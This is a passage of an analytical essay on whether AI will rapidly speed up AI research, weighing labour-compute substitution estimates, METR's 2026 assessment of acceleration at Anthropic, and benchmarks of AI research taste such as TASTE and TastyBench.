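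It isn't clear that −1 is right for AI research. Jones takes it partly from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the exponent for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. But that work studied differences between the people on research teams, so it measures how well one person's contribution can replace another's, not how well people can replace chips.

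He also argues from experience with computers. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Similarly, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, made huge gains on one important task without speeding up drug design much.

These are good examples of narrow skills that quickly run into other limits. Research taste may be different, because the choice of what to investigate affects the value of all the work that follows. Jones's formula leaves out this effect and would treat choosing experiments as one task among many, so even perfect choices would have limited value. His low estimate of the returns to intelligence is therefore strong evidence about faster execution but weaker evidence about better research direction.

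Jones thinks superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but much less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. AI research is somewhere in between, since its experiments run in software but need a lot of expensive hardware.

### Measuring substitution

Small differences in *ρ* change the cap so much that an estimate of *ρ* would have to be very precise to be useful. If labour and computing power have equal weights, the cap is 2 when *ρ* is −1, about 6 when it is −0.4, 32 when it is −0.2, and about 1,000 when it is −0.1.

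Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company that wants to keep its costs down should use more chips per employee. The size of this shift indicates how well chips can replace people. Whitfill and Wu compiled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024.

One version of the production function counts raw computing power. The other counts the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which need more computing power as the models grow. The margins below are standard errors that include uncertainty about the data.

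| Measure of computing power | Estimated elasticity (*σ*) | Margin | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | 0.68 | about 35 times as fast |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.30 | no faster |

The calculation in the last column assumes equal weights and treats the slightly negative estimate as zero, since an elasticity can't be negative. An elasticity of zero means extra labour is useless without more experiments.

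The results differ so much because the price of raw computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As chips got cheaper, companies didn't spend a growing share of their research budgets on staff, which they should have done if raw computing power and labour were complements. This suggests that the two are substitutes. But as near-frontier experiments got more expensive, companies spent a growing share on computing power, as they would if those experiments were hard to replace with labour.

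Whitfill and Wu favour the frontier version and conclude that computing power could be a major bottleneck, but they don't put much weight on the result because the data are so poor:

- The headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers.
- Many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.
- For research computing, they took OpenAI's reported ratio of research to training spending in 2024 and applied it to every company and year.

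The last shortcut is especially serious for the frontier version. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, which could make their estimate badly wrong.

The method also assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently. One commenter guessed that, for the same proportional increase, Anthropic would gain 2.5 times as much from researchers as from chips, although it spent about 0.28 times as much on researchers as on chips. Under Cobb-Douglas, those two ratios would be equal if the budget were divided efficiently, but they differ by a factor of nine. Companies may buy chips partly to serve customers or prepare for later automation, and they can hire and train only so many good researchers.

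Kwa bounds a different elasticity, the one between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding and other work were perfect complements, extra code would be useless without a matching increase in other work. Even if coding became instant, researchers could at most double their other work, by spending all their time on it, so code output could at most double too.

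An eightfold rise rules that out if the new code is comparable to the old. An elasticity of 0.3 would fit only if AI made coding about 114 times as fast and researchers now spent 3.5 percent of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5, which corresponds to an exponent of −1 or higher.

AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and researchers may produce code that contributes little. Even if half of the increase came from longer code, output would have risen about fourfold, which is still more than perfect complements allow. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. His bound is some evidence against the most severe bottlenecks between a researcher's own tasks, but it can't show whether labour can replace experiments.

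### Would a cap make today's researchers special?

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson argues that labour can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than one input can replace another in the fields economists have studied. He thinks there is a good chance that a shortage of computing power would slow a software intelligence explosion only in its late stages.

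Greenblatt objected that forecasts with low caps depend on an unstated assumption about the present. He imagined a company with today's chips and only one researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a median employee but thinks 10 times more slowly. Using Bob's labour as the formula's starting point, someone there could conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would work only about four times as fast as Bob. That conclusion is absurd, because real AI companies are already far more than four times as fast as Bob would be.

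A forecaster who predicts a low cap from today's starting point has to assume that labour and computing power are roughly in balance now. Greenblatt finds this suspicious because computing power has grown much faster than research staff. If the two were strong complements, that difference in growth should have left one of them nearly useless without more of the other.

Davidson accepted that this is evidence against strong complements, and said *ρ* should be above −0.2 in the simple formula, which is consistent with the AI Futures Project's −0.155. But he defended the assumption of balance, arguing that companies pay heavily for both top researchers and chips, so neither can be close to useless now.

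He also thought the objection was weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less than total computing power. That version also has the odd implication that a company of very slow thinkers would have no use for more chips, because it couldn't even use the ones it had. Davidson doubts this, since the slow thinkers could still run automated searches and larger experiments. Evolution produced intelligence through vast trial and error with almost no thought.

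Whether a cap of 10 implies a sudden change in returns at the level of today's human researchers depends on *ρ*. If *ρ* is −0.155, returns fall gradually as effective labour increases, with no sudden change at that level. Cutting effective labour to a hundredth of today's level would make research 5.8 times slower, while multiplying it by 100 would make research 2.9 times faster.

With the same cap and a *ρ* of −1, the cut would make research 90 times slower, and the increase would make it 9 times faster. The formula then implies that 1 percent more labour would speed up research today nine times as much as 1 percent more computing power, which is hard to reconcile with how much companies spend on chips. A cap near 10 is therefore more believable if labour and computing power are weak complements, in which case a company with 100 times the effective labour would still be well below the cap.

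### When the human spread stops predicting speed

The spread between human researchers determines the forecast only if better taste multiplies progress. The table shows how much going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher would add under each assumption. The calculation squares the median-to-best ratio, as the definition requires, and starts from 100 times today's effective labour with a cap of 20.

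| Median-to-best ratio | Speed-up if taste multiplies the result | Speed-up if taste counts as labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 3.7 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 6.25 | 39 | 1.9 |

Whether the best researcher is 2 or 6.25 times as good as the median changes the forecast about tenfold if taste multiplies the result, but hardly matters if taste counts as labour. If taste does count as labour, a larger survey of researchers would improve the forecast only a little, and measuring the value of labour when chips are scarce would improve it much more.

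The spread among human researchers could also stop being a guide to further gains, even if taste multiplies progress at first. That would happen if AI systems already got nearly everything they could from each experiment, or if their taste could improve only as fast as new experimental results arrived.

An unavoidable wait would also cap the gain if it came to take up most of the time. At a multiplier of 250, a year of ordinary progress takes about a day and a half. But if that year of progress included one month-long training run that later work had to wait for, and nobody found a way to shorten or avoid it, the multiplier couldn't exceed 12, however much better than the best human the AI was at choosing experiments.

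## What measurements of today's AI say about the estimates

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from the company's own use of AI. This is the most direct public evidence so far on how much AI speeds up a whole research programme. The AI systems involved still work mainly as assistants, so the result can't confirm or refute multipliers of 25 or 250 for systems that replace human researchers, but it helps show how gains on separate tasks turn into faster progress overall.

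The figures differ widely depending on what they measure, and several are Anthropic's own.

| Measurement | Result | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Training code improved by AI, April 2026 | runs 52 times as fast | self-reported by Anthropic |
| Staff productivity with the newest internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times | self-reported by Anthropic staff |
| Pace of progress, in the system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | self-reported by Anthropic |
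| Pace of progress, with unreleased models | 1.9 times | METR, using Anthropic's data |
| Pace of progress, with other companies' models added | 1.4 times | METR |

### Single tasks and whole programmes

Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up code that trains an AI model. It reports that the improved code ran about 3 times as fast as the original in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. These numbers measure the speed of the code, so they don't mean that the AI worked 52 times as fast as a person. They also depend on how inefficient the original code was. Engineers have already optimised the code for a company's largest training runs, so there is probably much less to gain there.

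The result on this task rose seventeenfold in eleven months. But in September 2026, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

Another striking single-task result comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (wrote it so that a computer can check every step) in 30 hours. Eight days later, Epoch AI published a test of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four others on tasks from its own work. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, none of the six met the standard it expects of an employee, although two of them lead its index of AI capabilities. Much office work lacks the clear goal and computer checking that a formal proof has.

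AI can speed up one research task enormously and still speed up research only modestly overall. METR's simpler timelines model calculates the overall effect with Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *f* of the research tasks in almost no time, the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Kwa guessed that *f* was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026, which gives a speed-up in labour of 1.33 to 2 times. For a 52-fold overall speed-up, AI would have to do about 98 percent of the tasks.

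Some of the remaining work is judgement. In the discussion of Kwa's note on Anthropic's code output, one reader reported testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones "about as often as before".

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its researchers saw test results for unreleased models, data on staffing and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust.

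The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes findings that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Without the newest internal results, the figure was 1.7, so someone looking only at public models would have seen less acceleration.

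The confidence interval doesn't account for every choice METR had to make. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Overall, METR judges the figure to be about 2, but wouldn't be surprised if it were really 1.3 or 3.

The index itself is also open to doubt. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports another of METR's caveats, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. An ordinary pace would then look like an acceleration. Gaining twice as many points per year also means doing twice as much research only if every point takes the same amount of research. If later points take more,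 the index understates the change.

Even so, the result surprised people who study the question closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power.

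In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its Opus 5 model had not met the threshold and was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold, and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

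By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, published a few days later, still did not declare the threshold crossed. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody could be confident of that after METR's report.

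METR and Anthropic could agree about the data and still disagree about the threshold because they use different baselines. METR compares recent progress with the average pace over nineteen months, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The same recent progress is a smaller acceleration when measured against a faster baseline.

### From twice the pace to a progress multiplier

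METR's figure also can't be used directly in the forecasts, because it includes progress from growth in training compute, which the progress multiplier leaves out. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute roughly half of AI progress to that growth, and METR is confident that the growth did not speed up. If that half of progress kept its old pace while the total doubled, the other half must have gone 3 times as fast (the average of 1 and 3 is 2).

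METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. That share alone would make algorithmic progress 2.6 times as fast as before. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace, the same calculation gives 1.5 to 4.2 times.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks AI caused less than half of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips too.

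Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute an exponent of 0.45. If both inputs double, progress also doubles, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent leaves 44 percent for AI, which is consistent with his claim. AI would then make algorithmic progress only about 1.9 times as fast.

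In this argument, the extra chips are an inference from Anthropic's incentives. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total spending on computing has been growing fourfold each year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But spending was also growing quickly before October 2025, so this growth helps explain the acceleration only if compute for experiments grew faster than it had before.

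The progress multiplier holds computing power fixed, so gains from extra chips don't count towards it. Crediting AI for those chips is reasonable when asking what caused the acceleration, since the company would have had less use for them without AI. The true multiplier could still be somewhat higher than 1.9 or 2.6, because researchers before October 2025 already had some help from AI and faced easier problems.

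### What staff estimates imply about the value of labour

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls that people answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its coarse, badly framed questions.

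People can misjudge whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. AI made them 19 percent slower, but they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools in that trial are now far out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to AI's effect in 2026, but the developers' error is still a good reason for caution about self-reported speedups.

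A twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with METR's doubling. Under Greenblatt's rule, 12 times as much labour makes algorithmic progress 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55). If algorithms account for half of all progress, overall progress is about 2.5 times as fast, which is within METR's range.

The same reasoning can run backwards to estimate how much labour is worth. If progress rises as labour to the power of *b*, then

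*b* = ln(speed-up in algorithmic progress) / ln(gain in productivity).

The table gives *b* for the two estimates of AI's contribution and three possible values of the true productivity gain.

| True gain in productivity | *b* if AI made progress 1.9 times as fast | *b* if AI made progress 2.6 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 6 times | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 12 times (staff estimate) | 0.26 | 0.38 |

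If the staff estimates are right, *b* is close to one third, the value implied by Forethought's 2024 interviews about fast copies of every employee. If staff exaggerate their productivity gains, *b* must be higher, because a smaller gain in productivity produced the same acceleration. Exaggerated estimates would therefore be a reason to expect a larger acceleration from full automation.

METR's simpler model fits less well. Its exponent for labour is 0.35 or less, so even a speed-up of 1.9 would require researchers to get through more than 6 times as much work. For that, AI would have to do about 84 percent of research tasks, compared with Kwa's guess of 25 to 50 percent in January. Either AI took over tasks very quickly during 2026, or extra labour speeds up research more than the model assumes.

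These estimates of *b* are rough because the index covers a whole year, while the poll covers one month and only the people using the newest model. The estimates also provide almost no evidence about whether scarce experiments will eventually cap the gain. In the earlier example with a cap of 20, ten times as much labour speeds up research nearly as much as it would without a cap, and METR's uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two.

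### Whether the acceleration will continue

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A simple version of such a calculation starts from the pace of progress having doubled in about a year. If each further doubling needs the same amount of progress, the next takes half a year at the new pace, the one after takes a quarter of a year, and so on, for a total of one more year.

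Whether progress runs away depends on how much shorter each doubling is than the last, which can't be determined from a single doubling. In the AI Futures Project's median case, where only taste improves, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, so the next would take over a year and progress would never run away. METR's data are consistent with doublings getting either shorter or longer, especially since METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

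METR found no significant obstacles in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it got more detailed information. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

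### Testing research taste

So far, the acceleration has come mostly from AI helping people carry out research. Forecasts of AI surpassing the best human researchers rely on its research taste, and current models do poorly on the few tests of it.

The most careful test is *TASTE*, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026. A model sees two proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, starting from questions based on real ones. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 of the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

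The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other and was strongly confident. Other researchers agreed with that preference 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could produce.

Even the 60 percent is only about two standard errors above chance. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would do this well roughly a third of the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, and showed a similar gain when it scored proposals one at a time, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation.

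Some of the models' errors have little to do with taste. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs that shared a question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Developers might be able to fix such faults fairly quickly, and scores could then jump without any deeper improvement in judgement.

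The models tested were released within less than a year of each other, and nearly all scored at chance level. Their scores therefore can't be used to estimate how fast AI systems are gaining taste, or to check the gain in taste that the forecasts assume for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

In a biology test for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 system card, teams of experts used the model to plan difficult projects. Mowshowitz quotes the card as describing "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a small variation on existing work was. But the teams mostly thought they couldn't have finished the task in time without the model. METR found a similar combination of great usefulness and unreliable judgment in the AI systems at Anthropic.

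### Whether taste is one quantity

The human results are a bigger problem for the forecasts than the models' scores. Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 percent only for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, and those made up less than a fifth of the total.

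A simple model shows how little the researchers had in common. If two people's scores follow bell curves with a correlation of *ρ*, they prefer the same proposal with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π.

Agreement of 53 percent implies a correlation of about 0.09. Agreement of 68 percent implies 0.54.

If taste were one well-defined skill, as the forecasts assume, and these ten people had plenty of it, they should have agreed much more often. Baig and colleagues found that in 17 percent of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful or better-informed researchers would make fewer of these mistakes, which fits the idea that taste can be measured on a single scale.

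But 23 percent of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Experiments could show who was right, so these disagreements might reflect real differences in taste. Another 21 percent came from valuing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Experiments can't settle those, and a researcher who ranks high by one set of values may rank low by another.

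Agreement may also have been low because one AI system wrote all the proposals and then filtered them for quality, which could have left many pairs almost equally good. When researchers' scores differed by at least two points, agreement on pairs from different questions rose from 64 to 79 percent. People can apparently recognise large differences in quality even if they can't rank similar proposals. The participants also weren't the best researchers at a leading company, who might agree more.

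The result should still lower confidence in the median-to-best ratio of about 4, because people may rate their colleagues' taste partly by whether they share the same values. Respondents could also be judging colleagues by their record of successful projects, which is probably a better guide to taste than one proposal but depends a lot on luck.

### Looking for taste above the human level

TASTE can't detect an AI with better taste than its human judges. A model that noticed a flaw they had all missed in their preferred proposal would choose the other one and lose marks. A test for superhuman taste has to compare the model's judgements with how the proposed research turned out.

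*TastyBench* (Mahajan and two coauthors, 2025) tests whether models can predict which papers will gain citations fastest. It uses 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models with reinforcement learning, ranked by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Models read short descriptions of the methods, with the results removed, and chose the more promising of each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 predicted the ranking about equally badly, and longer summaries didn't help much.

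For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true one when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results. Mahajan and coauthors treat that correlation as a rough lower limit for superhuman taste and conclude that the models fell short of it. No people took the test, so they don't claim that the models were worse than people. Newer models might do better.

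Citations are a poor measure of an idea's value, because papers with famous authors or large computing budgets attract more of them. The sample also contains only published papers, so it can't show whether a model would recognise an idea that was going to fail. A reader of *TastyBench* suggested giving a model a description of a field as it stood when the model's training data ended, asking it for new research proposals, and checking them against the methods that later worked. That would test whether the model can come up with good ideas as well as choose between them, though it would penalise a good idea that nobody had tried.

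An AI company could run a better test on its own experiments. Before each one, its best researchers and its models would predict the result, and the company would score their predictions. The test could show that a model predicts better than every researcher. To learn how much that extra skill helps, the company would also have to let the model choose some experiments, let researchers choose others with the same computing power, and compare how much each set improved the next AI system.
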